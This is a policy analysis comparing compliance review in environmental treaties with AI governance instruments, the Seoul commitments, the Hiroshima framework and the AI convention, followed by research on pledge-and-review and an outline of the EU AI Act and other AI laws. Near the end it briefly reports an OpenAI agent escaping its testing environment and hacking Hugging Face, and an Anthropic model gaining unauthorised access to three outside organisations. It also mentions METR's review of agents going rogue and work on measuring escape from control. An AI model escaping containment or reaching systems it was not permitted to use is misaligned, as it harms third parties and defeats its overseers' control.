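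The objection that METR is too close to Anthropic is serious, though METR's published reviews don't read as deferential. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses, with some damage to its reputation, and a bank can't do that to its supervisors.

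More access would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that auditors also need something definite to audit. Cotra explains that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. METR's conclusions therefore rest heavily on expert judgement, which readers can't test when the evidence behind it is confidential.

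METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and all four had signed in Seoul and published a framework. The signatories that never published one did not take part, and METR had no power to require them to.

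## How would the same shortfall be handled under each system?

METR's joint review covered only the four companies that agreed to take part. A treaty committee can often act without a government's agreement, but how far it can proceed depends on its rules and on what has gone wrong. The table compares the five systems on the six questions.

| Question | Montreal committee | Paris committee | AI convention | Hiroshima framework | Seoul commitments |
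|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the promise? | The treaty, with later deadlines for developing countries | Each country writes its own plan; the treaty fixes the reporting duties | The treaty, with a choice of how to cover private companies | The G7 code lists eleven actions; taking part is optional | Common steps for all; each company sets its own thresholds |
| What must the promiser report? | Production and trade figures every year | A plan every five years, reports every two | A first report within two years; format undecided | A questionnaire every twelve months | A safety framework by February 2025, and how it applies the commitments |
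| What starts a case? | The secretariat, another government or the country itself | A missing document or the country's own request; faulty reports only with its consent | Undecided | No procedure | No procedure |
| Who reviews? | Ten governments, then all the Parties | Twelve experts | The Conference of the Parties, which has not met | OECD staff, for completeness only | Nobody with a mandate |
| What may the reviewer say or do? | Recommend help, a caution or a loss of rights | Hold talks, recommend an action plan, find that a document is missing | Make non-binding recommendations | Ask for more information, remove a listing | – |
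| What follows if nothing changes? | Possible loss of funding or trading rights | More letters and invitations | Undecided | Possible loss of a place on a web page | Nothing |

Two invented cases show how these rules would work. In the first, a report never arrives, and in the second, a report arrives on time but describes a safeguard that is not in place. In both cases, the country is middle-income with a competent civil service and the company is a large AI developer, so neither can blame a shortage of staff. The steps follow written rules or real past cases unless marked as a guess.

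### Case one: the report never comes

Under the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat would notice the shortfall first, because it needs the country's figures for its annual data report. It would ask the government for an explanation and, after three months without a reply, tell the committee. Another government could also complain. The Meeting of the Parties could then name the country in a published decision and caution it. If the government still did not respond, the Parties could take away the country's access to the Multilateral Fund and its later deadlines, as the committee recommended for Mauritania in 1995.

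The Paris committee would have to open a case without waiting for a complaint. It would write to the government and offer a meeting, and it could issue a finding that the report was missing. The country's name would probably be left out of the committee's own report, though this is a guess based on the members still being divided about naming in July 2026.

The Paris Agreement also has a second route. If a country's report is more than twelve months late, the secretariat arranges, in consultation with the country, for it to attend a session where other governments ask about its progress, according to the UNFCCC report on the July meeting. A government therefore can't avoid questions by not filing a report, and missing the session would give the committee grounds for another case. The government might have to wait, though, since only 49 of the 194 Parties had been through a session by 10 July,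 and another 37 were due at the next one.

Under the AI convention, only the duty to report and the two-year deadline are certain. The Council of Europe's staff would notice the missing report, and another government could raise it if the Conference met (guess). The Conference might then recommend that the country file its report, and might name the country (guess). Governments that wanted the Conference to act could cite Article 1(3) of the convention, under which the follow-up mechanism exists "to ensure effective implementation". It would be hard to argue that a mechanism that ignored missing reports served that purpose. The matter would probably stop at the recommendation (guess), because the convention provides for no further step.

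Under the Hiroshima framework, the OECD can remove a company from the brand page once its last report is more than a year old. A company that has only pledged to file is not on that page, so it cannot be removed. Mistral AI was in that position at the end of November 2026, six months after the OECD (2026) included it in a published list of pledges. The rules do not provide for a public statement that a report is missing in either case, and nobody outside the OECD has a right to ask for one.

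Other voluntary schemes do publish such statements. Companies that join the UN Global Compact pledge to run their businesses responsibly and to report on their progress. The Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* lists 4,782 members that have missed a deadline, with the country, industry and date for each. A British software firm and a Peruvian consumer lender appear there for missing the 31 July 2026 deadline. Listing a company doesn't involve judging how it behaves, so it requires no experts or hearing.

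Under the Seoul commitments, outside groups would notice the shortfall, as they did when eight signatories published no framework. They can name the company and draw their own conclusions, whereas the Paris committee's members have not agreed to go that far. But the company doesn't have to answer them, and the matter ends when those groups and the press lose interest.

### Case two: the safeguard that isn't there

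The second case needs a slightly different safeguard for each system. Suppose the ozone country reports an export licensing system that its customs officers don't apply. The Paris country describes inspectors who check gas pipelines for leaks, but has never hired any. The country in the AI convention reports an independent body that oversees police use of facial recognition, but the body has no staff. The company writes in its Hiroshima report and its safety framework that outside experts test every model before release, when they don't.

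In all five systems, whoever counts the reports would count this one as received. Someone would have to know more than the document contains.

The ozone treaty offers the best chance of that, because importing countries also report their trade. Their figures might show shipments that the exporter's figures don't (guess). A government that spotted this could file a complaint. The committee would then have trouble proving anything, since it can't investigate inside the accused country uninvited and, as in Lebanon's case, might have to accept that government's own figures. If the evidence was good, the Parties could caution the country by name or go further. They would probably ask for more information if the evidence was disputed (guess).

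Under the Paris Agreement, a team of experts would review the report, though perhaps not soon. By July 2026, eighteen months after most first reports were due, experts had carried out 84 reviews. Both the reviewers and other governments at the question session might ask about the inspectors.

The case would probably still never reach the committee, though this is a guess. The committee would need the country's consent, and UNFCCC's note on the rule limits the rule to inconsistencies with the Agreement's reporting guidelines. A report could describe nonexistent inspectors clearly and completely and still be consistent with those guidelines. Neither other governments nor the public can bring a complaint instead.

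Under the AI convention, residents and journalists would be the most likely to find out that the oversight body was empty. They could tell the Conference only if it chose to hear them (guess). Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, thinks that restricted participation in the negotiations weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy, but sees an opportunity for more participatory follow-up. This case is a good argument for more participation, because the people the police have scanned would know about the problem long before a foreign ministry did. The Conference could then issue a recommendation about the country, if its rules allowed that and the country couldn't block it (guess).

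The OECD's staff would check that the company's report was complete and then publish it. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) objected in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* that an organisation earns the Hiroshima brand by completing the form, even if the facts in it are wrong, and this is true on the day the organisation files.

Afterwards, the OECD could delist the company because the company's actions didn't match its report. This ground doesn't depend on what the company knew, so it would apply even if the compliance team had believed that the testing took place. But someone would have to bring the evidence, and the rules provide no way to submit it. If the OECD did delist the company, it would probably remove it from the page without publishing an explanation (guess).

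A false safety framework could even improve a company's standing with outsiders. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies on eight promises they made in 2023, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The scores were based on what companies had publicly disclosed, which is usually all that outsiders have. A convincing description of tests that never took place would earn marks under this method. Someone with inside access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, might discover the truth and publish it, but the commitments contain no next step, so any further action would have to come from national law.

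### Which parts are missing?

None of the three AI instruments yet combines pledge and review, in which participants set their own promises and others examine them. The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code are pledges without review, although the Hiroshima reporting framework adds a common form and a place to publish the answers. The AI convention consists mostly of fixed duties, and its closest equivalent to a pledge is the declaration in which each government chooses how to deal with private companies. The convention also has a body that could review states, so it could come to resemble the Paris Agreement if the Conference adopts suitable rules.

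All three lack a trigger for follow-up. For a missing report, a passed deadline is enough, and the OECD could start immediately by publishing a list like the Global Compact's. A false report is harder because someone who knows about it needs a right to complain, and governments have long disagreed about granting one. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* reports that, during talks on a committee for the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, Australia argued that letting countries raise concerns about each other's performance would conflict with a consultative, non-confrontational procedure. Barring such complaints makes little difference when a report is missing, but it excludes some of the few who might know that a report is false.

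The next gap is the lack of a reviewer. The Seoul commitments don't provide for one, and the OECD has staff who read the reports but aren't allowed to assess their substance. da Mota and colleagues propose a council of governments, companies and other interested groups to review and assess the reports. As they describe it, the council would mainly collect good practice and advise on policy, which wouldn't expose an invented safety test. To do that, it would need to see evidence. The OECD can already ask for supporting information that it won't publish, so the council could begin with that power if the G7 countries agreed to share it.

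None of the AI instruments produces a conclusion about a named participant either, though the convention's Conference might be able to reach one. Removing a company's logo is not equivalent, because a reader can't tell whether the company gave false information, forgot to renew or asked to leave.

Finally, none of the three offers help that a participant can lose, as Russia could have lost its ozone grants. The Council of Europe's training and the OECD's simpler form come without conditions, and a large AI developer wouldn't miss either. Da Mota and colleagues suggest that governments could require a Hiroshima report by law or make it a condition of public contracts or funding, which a developer might miss. This would deal with most of the first case, but it would help with the second only if the officials buying the software checked the report against the product.

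A deadline and a public list work equally well for states and companies, as the Global Compact shows, but complaints do not. Governments in a treaty have a recognised interest in each other's performance. A developer that accused a competitor of inventing its safety tests would have an obvious commercial motive, and might not want anyone asking about its own tests. A protected route for employees to complain would probably be more useful than a right for rivals to do so.

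### Should AI agreements copy the environmental model?

Several authors have proposed the Paris Agreement as a model for AI. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* (2026) recommends voluntary commitments, shared goals, peer accountability and technical help, introduced in phases. Its premise is that imposing goals on governments does not increase participation, and that giving them complete freedom to set their own does not produce results. The point about complete freedom describes Seoul quite well.

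The proposal would improve on the present AI instruments in the first case, since somebody would at least write to the late filer. It would do much less in the second, because peers can hold a government to account only for what they can see, and technical help does not solve the problem when a government could have hired inspectors but chose not to.

*AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), an essay on the Australian website Pearls and Irritations, recognises part of this problem. It calls for trust based on verification because AI output is hard to verify, and then offers Paris as a useful model. These ideas don't fit together easily, because the Paris system is good at establishing that a document exists but much weaker at checking whether it is true.

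*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on different features of climate policy, namely regular scientific assessment and rules that governments keep updating. A scientific panel for AI could help a reviewer decide what good testing looks like, but it would not find out whether a particular company had done any.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, available substitutes and money for countries that would otherwise lose out, but warns that AI moves faster, involves a wider range of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition.

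A slow decision does little harm when a report is missing, but it is a serious problem in the second case, where nobody tested the model. Under the ozone treaty, if the accused government uses all its time to reply, a decision on a complaint takes more than four months at best, and over a year if the complaint just misses an annual meeting. By then, the developer might have replaced the model.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) gives the fullest treatment. It considers a worldwide framework convention on AI, separate from the Council of Europe's. A framework convention sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. This makes it easier for rival governments to join and allows time to learn more about the technology before settling the rules.

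The drawback is that the details can take a very long time. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after its parent climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The Montreal Protocol followed its own parent convention by only about four months, but Villalobos and Maas treat it as an exception. They also warn that some governments might join the general treaty but refuse the protocols, or treat the treaty's minimum requirements as the most they have to do.

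They therefore want the treaty to include specific duties wherever governments already agree, and an institution that can verify compliance from the start. If that is impossible, they would settle for basic systems that the Conference of the Parties can develop without a new protocol. They would also give the Parties a list of protocols to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or the benefits of AI depend on compliance.

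The proposal's fallback handles the missing report and the false report about as well as the Paris Agreement does. A Conference could handle the missing report with a deadline, a reminder and a public list, and the AI convention's Conference could adopt all three in its rules. The false report requires the proposal's first choice, a verifying institution, but the proposal doesn't specify who that would be. Its market condition would add the financial consequence that the existing instruments lack.

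Other authors think that arms control is the better model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system and so left room for violations. It argues that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. The second case strongly supports this argument, because an inspector who asked to see the test results would learn more than the OECD can from the questionnaire.

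*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a possible treaty with a dispute procedure borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any Party may raise a concern about another, experts carry out inspections, and an executive council rules within hours or days. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring or make the Party give up AI hardware. The short timetable is meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

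This design handles both cases, but it would require a great deal from governments that could not agree in Paris or New Delhi even to follow up on missing safety frameworks. It would also be excessive for a late questionnaire about watermarks and staff training. The draft treaty deals with dangers that its supporters consider catastrophic, while most of what the AI convention and the Hiroshima code cover is less serious.

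Neither model applies to governments or companies that never join. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris*, which draws lessons for AI summits from the climate conferences, says the United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol nearly wrecked the plan to cap emissions. DeepSeek never signed in Seoul, so publishing nothing would not have broken any promise made there.

The lawyers Caroline Foster and Christina Voigt (2024), in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, compare compliance committees with courts and find the committees quicker, cheaper and better suited to interests that all countries share. Voigt co-chairs the Paris committee, so she has both expertise and a stake in the subject. They concede that committees need more follow-up than courts and that their conclusions are not legally binding. They don't discuss AI, but their reasoning applies well to the first case, where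 a lawsuit over a late report would be excessive. In the second case, a court's power to demand documents might be worth the extra time and money.

Even a strict AI treaty might depend on the kind of findings that environmental committees already make. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. Other writers expect violations to bring sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, or want countries to hold keys to each other's AI hardware. Finke makes the less hopeful assumption that no country can switch off another's machines, and concludes that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This would work only if someone established that a violation had happened and which country was responsible, as the ozone committee does for its Parties.

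## Does review without penalties change behaviour?

Finke's imagined treaty would depend on governments' fear for their reputations, and the three AI instruments have little else to rely on. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about how much that fear changes what governments do. Some think that most governments mean to keep their promises and mainly need clear rules and help. Others think that governments keep the easy promises anyway and break the hard ones unless doing so would hurt them. Later tests suggest that review affects what people promise more than what they do, although repeated review of the same government may bring modest improvements.

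### Two theories of why promises fail

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states generally try to comply with their treaties. A government usually signs only what suits it, after long negotiations at home and abroad. Its officials then follow the treaty as they follow other rules, because reopening every decision takes time and money. They also feel bound by law, so it is hard to persuade them to violate a treaty outright.

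When a state fails to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes look for three causes before they suspect bad faith. The treaty may be unclear, so two governments can honestly read it differently. The state may lack the means to comply. A treaty on sulphur emissions, for example, is ultimately meant to change what power stations and drivers do, so a government needs laws, money and technical skill to carry it out. Or the change may take years. Chayes and Chayes accept that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of obeying them, but they consider deliberate violation rare. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

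"On Compliance" assumes that states generally tend to keep their treaty commitments, but acknowledges that this can't be proven. It is unclear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The paper also distinguishes complying with a treaty from solving the problem the treaty addresses. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, an AI company could keep to its own risk threshold and still fail to prevent harm because the threshold was too lax.

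Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what it proves. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose their commitments, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

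Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They use the example of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent that agree to cut them. Each would gain for a while by keeping its own tariffs up as the other's came down. What deters it is the prospect that the other will retaliate. Suppose that cheating once brings a gain of g, that each period of retaliation costs the cheat c, and that each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. The deal holds as long as

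g ≤ c × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

where n is the number of periods of retaliation. In their model, two periods are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and even endless retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Without retaliation, the right-hand side is zero, and governments keep only the promises that none of them would gain from breaking. Review can still help if embarrassment harms a government. Much of the disagreement is about how much it does, and whether governments make this kind of calculation at all. Chayes and Chayes doubt that they do.

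The theories predict different results for a committee that can only help and prompt. If Chayes and Chayes are right, shortfalls should be most common where resources are scarce or the rules are new, and should shrink as governments receive money, advice and clarification. If Downs and colleagues are right, governments should do the easy things a committee asks for and avoid or weaken the difficult ones. The committees' records include both kinds of result. Belize and Libya filed their overdue biosafety reports after receiving both money and a caution. The Paris committee's letters to silent governments produced more replies than plans.

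### What the treaty record can't settle

Both sides use the Montreal Protocol as evidence. Chayes and Chayes point out that four years after governments signed it, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption as required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't report without technical help. This is good evidence for assistance, at least with reporting.

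Downs and colleagues are less impressed by the CFC cuts themselves. They cite economists who concluded that polluters were already willing to make the reductions in the protocol, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. This criticism is stronger against the original text than against later versions. The 1987 treaty required a 50 per cent cut by 2000, but by June 1990 its members had agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000.

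That promise was much deeper, but by then the treaty also had its fund and its trade restrictions. The treaty's success could be due to the money, the trade restrictions, the arrival of substitutes or the committee's letters, and there is no way to test the effect of the letters alone. Downs and colleagues themselves think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

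Oil tankers make a better comparison, because the rules changed while the problem stayed the same. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector can see in port. Owners complied almost perfectly, even though the tanks cost money and took up cargo space. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Supporters of what Downs and colleagues call the managerial approach, the view that Chayes and Chayes represent, treat this as a success for transparency. But the visible rule and the penalty arrived together, so this case doesn't separate their effects either. It does suggest that a commitment should concern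 something an outsider can check.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, ran the same laboratory game with and without a review, using 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of five. Each player received five cheap chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen expensive ones worth a euro each. Every chip a player gave up paid all five members 5 cents each, so giving always cost the giver more than it returned.

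The group also risked a disaster that would cost every member €20. This loss was certain if the group gave 50 chips or fewer. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero when the group gave all 100. Only 25 of the chips were cheap, so the group couldn't reduce the risk without giving up expensive ones.

Each group first chose a target, and each member then pledged a number of chips. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Members gave their chips in two stages, and after each stage they could see what the others had given. In the groups with a review, members also graded each other from 1 to 6, the scale used in German schools, and everyone saw the average grades. The grades had no effect on winnings. The table shows how the timing of the review mattered.

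| When players graded each other | Average proposal for the group's target | Chips actually given, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 79 | 35–78 |
| After pledging | 92 | 54–85 |
| Between the two giving stages | 85 | 30–92 |
| At the end | 92 | 25–95 |

Review raised the groups' targets significantly in two of the three versions, and pledges a little in all three. Contributions hardly changed when the grading came after the pledges or halfway through. When it came at the end, groups gave 19 per cent more on average than groups without a review, which would lower the risk of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. But that difference could well be due to chance (P = 0.112), and one of those groups gave only 25 chips, the lowest figure in the experiment.

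Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of review on giving. Review led groups to set higher targets, people with higher targets pledged more, and people who heard high pledges expected more from the others and gave more themselves. This indirect effect was fragile. Almost everyone who pledged little gave little, but so did some of those who pledged a lot. The six groups that made disaster certain averaged 1.66 free riders (people who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage), compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful groups. Once the others saw someone holding back, they cut their own contributions.

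In all three versions, players graded themselves higher than their peers graded them. This is a mild reason for caution about any system in which participants report on their own performance.

This experiment avoids the selection problem that makes treaties hard to study, because participants did not choose whether to face a review. They could also see exactly what the others gave, which made conditions more favourable to review than in a real agreement, where reviewers mostly depend on self-reports. Conditions were less favourable in that the students played for money only once, without an audience at home, and a government may care more about its reputation than a student identified by a letter. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that they left out public attention. They found no evidence that review does harm, and recommend combining it with other measures.

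Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, also found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation in their experiment, although they think it can act as a safeguard. They also tested the popular idea that participants should start with something easy to build trust, but this didn't build greater trust. That is a problem for the approach that Chayes and Chayes describe as common in environmental treaties, in which governments begin with light duties and tighten them as they gain experience. The ozone treaty did tighten its duties successfully, but again money and trade restrictions supported it.

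The effect of review also depends on what reviewers can do. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) models a process in which each party proposes its own contribution and all parties must then accept the whole set. Each party therefore has some power over a weak pledge, because it can withhold acceptance. The signatories in Seoul had no such power over each other's thresholds, and readers of the OECD's register have none either.

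### Reviewing the same government again and again

Human rights treaties provide more encouraging evidence. A state that joins the UN's convention against torture must report within a year and then at least every four years. A committee of independent experts questions the state's officials in person and publishes recommendations. Most commentators don't consider such recommendations legally binding.

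Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied 154 of these states between 1988 and 2014. They measured conduct with an index of how well a state protects people from torture, disappearances, arbitrary detention and similar abuses, so they didn't have to rely on governments' own claims of improvement. On this index, zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation.

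Richer or more committed governments may be more likely both to report and to stop torture, so a simple comparison between states that reported and states that didn't would be misleading. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each state was to be reviewed each year, given its wealth, population, institutions, degree of democracy and past record. They then gave more weight to states that had behaved unexpectedly, for example by taking part when their circumstances made that unlikely, and looked at the index two years after each review.

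A single review had an effect of 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The history of reviews mattered more, and each additional review was associated with an improvement of about 0.235. For comparison, Argentina improved by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the army and police, and Ukraine improved by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution.

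Those are large changes for a meeting in Geneva to match, so there is reason for caution. The weighting adjusts only for differences the researchers could measure. If unmeasured differences already made participating governments better by more than about 0.1 on the index, the result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual level. A government's private willingness to reform could plausibly account for a difference that large. However, the states that never reported began with better records than the others and later fell behind, so the result isn't simply due to well-behaved governments being the ones that took part.

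At the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 members had never filed a first report, and another 37 had a later report overdue. Somalia's first report was 26 years late. Democracies tended to admit problems in their reports, while autocracies often whitewashed their records. New democracies filed less often, but their reports were unusually good.

Creamer and Simmons argue that even an evasive report can be useful, because other people respond to it. Campaign groups and national human rights institutions may send the committee their own "shadow reports". In 49 reviews between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each government report, and its members used them to question officials. Journalists and members of parliament at home could then take up what the committee said. This gives a government a reason to improve even when no other state is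 threatening it, a reason the tariff model leaves out. Creamer and Simmons expect this process to work poorly in stable autocracies, where campaigning is dangerous.

Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, look for evidence of how review without penalties might change behaviour under four human rights treaties. They describe campaigners applying pressure, officials absorbing the committees' standards, governments learning to collect better data, and courts drawing on the committees' work. They do not test whether any of these caused the improvements. They also report serious weaknesses in the committees, whose members are unpaid and overworked. By 2000, almost half of the elected members had worked for governments.

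During the 1980s, a Soviet-led group of members prevented the committees from judging individual states and wanted them to publish only general comments addressed to all states. After the Cold War, the committees began to issue recommendations to each state. The OECD's analysis of the Hiroshima reports resembles the earlier arrangement because it does not name companies in its findings.

### Do AI companies keep promises that nobody enforces?

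The studies of AI companies measure whether the companies kept their promises, not whether promising or being reviewed changed what they did. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 promises to the White House, and OpenAI got 83 per cent. That could mean that the promises worked or that OpenAI had promised things it was already doing. Nobody can tell which without knowing what OpenAI would have done if it hadn't made the promises. The scores are also limited because they rest on public disclosures.

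The research cited in the International AI Safety Report has the same limits. Its finding that companies did better at labelling AI-generated content than at protecting model weights still fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, because labelling is probably much cheaper than defending weights against a state determined to steal them.

The Seoul commitments show a similar split between easy and demanding promises. Most signatories published a safety framework, which requires little change in how a company builds its models. Holding back a valuable model would require much more, and the Future of Life Institute's panel found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promise to do so.

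Anthropic and OpenAI now make slowing down conditional on competitors verifiably doing the same. This is very close to the bargain in the tariff model, in which each side cooperates only as long as the other does. Offering training or a simpler form would not solve this problem.

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest to the system that seemed to work against torture. METR is an outside organisation, it has returned several times, and its access has grown. However, Anthropic invited METR in, and a company willing to do that may be unusually open to criticism. Because Anthropic is a single volunteer, its response can't show how xAI or Mistral would respond to the same kind of review.

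Creamer and Simmons describe an American law that made companies disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. Most of the early reports were useless because companies typically wrote that they couldn't tell. Some companies then began to trace their suppliers, and outside auditors learned to certify minerals as "conflict free", so the poor early reports didn't prove that reporting was pointless. But the law required these companies to report, and Creamer and Simmons note that domestic systems of this kind are usually backed by some power to punish.

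The OECD could run a better test than any of these at very little cost. By the end of November 2026, more than thirty organisations that had pledged to complete the Hiroshima questionnaire still had no new report on the register. The OECD could send a personal reminder to half of them, chosen at random, and see whether that half filed more often than the rest. With so few organisations, the test would detect only a large effect, and it would measure filing rather than safety. But it would avoid the selection problem, because the organisations wouldn't decide who got a reminder.

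### Which of the conditions do the AI instruments meet?

Review seems to have done most good where the same experts questioned a government repeatedly and people in that country used the results. It is hard to say which of these features mattered. Creamer and Simmons estimated the effect of repetition directly, but every state they studied faced the same kind of expert committee, so they couldn't compare expert review with review by other governments. They looked for media coverage and parliamentary debate only in Latin America, which they chose because its fairly open politics made such effects plausible. The tanker and laboratory cases suggest that reviewers also need to be able to observe the conduct they are reviewing.

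| Condition | AI convention | Hiroshima framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rounds | Required, but the interval is undecided | Every twelve months, loosely kept | One deadline, now past |
| Independent reviewers | None in the text; the Conference consists of governments | None; OECD staff check completeness | None in the text; outside groups review on their own initiative or by invitation |
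| Conclusions about each participant | Undecided | No | Only from outside groups |
| People at home who can use the results | Campaigners and national oversight bodies, if the reports are public | Customers, staff and journalists, but few seem to know the scheme well | Watchdog groups and journalists |
| Conduct that outsiders can check | Partly, for example whether an oversight body exists | Little beyond the published answers | Whether a framework exists, but rarely whether the company follows it |

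A domestic audience that can press for change is harder to find for a company than for a government. Voters can remove a minister who ignores a critical report, but not the head of an AI developer. Customers and employees can leave if they know about the report, and a large customer that knows about it can ask for evidence before signing a contract.

The AI convention could meet more of these conditions than the other two if its Conference invites shadow reports and lets independent experts draft its conclusions. It would still be slow, because first reports are due in April 2029 at the earliest. On a four-year cycle like the torture committee's, no member would have to file a third report before 2037. Annual Hiroshima reports could reach a third round years earlier, but the OECD would first have to let someone assess them.

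## What laws stand behind the voluntary AI commitments?

Russia answered the ozone committee's questions because it could otherwise have lost grants and export markets. The three AI instruments have no such backing of their own, but some of their commitments are now required by law. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws on the most powerful models. These laws overlap to different degrees with the voluntary promises to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents.

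| Law | Who has the main safety duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; questions sent, no known fine |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026; no known penalty case |
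| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of very large, state-of-the-art systems | The science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly on hold |

### The EU AI Act

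The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models that may pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control, must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

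The Act covers safety frameworks through a code of practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to write a framework, apply it and give it to the AI Office, though the public may see only a summary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Nobody could make Mistral publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, but if one of its models poses a systemic risk, the AI Office can now ask the company for the document.

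Providers have owed these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. It was a kind of facilitative follow-up with a known end date. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, warned its members that the amendment did not postpone the AI Office's powers.

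Since 2 August the office has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms the ceiling on these fines. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed out on 11 September (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

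The EU system has several triggers, none of which needs the company's consent. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. Firms that build products on someone else's model can complain about the supplier through a separate channel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of 60 independent scientists can vote by simple majority to send the office an alert, and the office can then request documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes.

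The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties.

Two of those companies have since come under closer scrutiny. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima framework have no equivalent of these formal requests.

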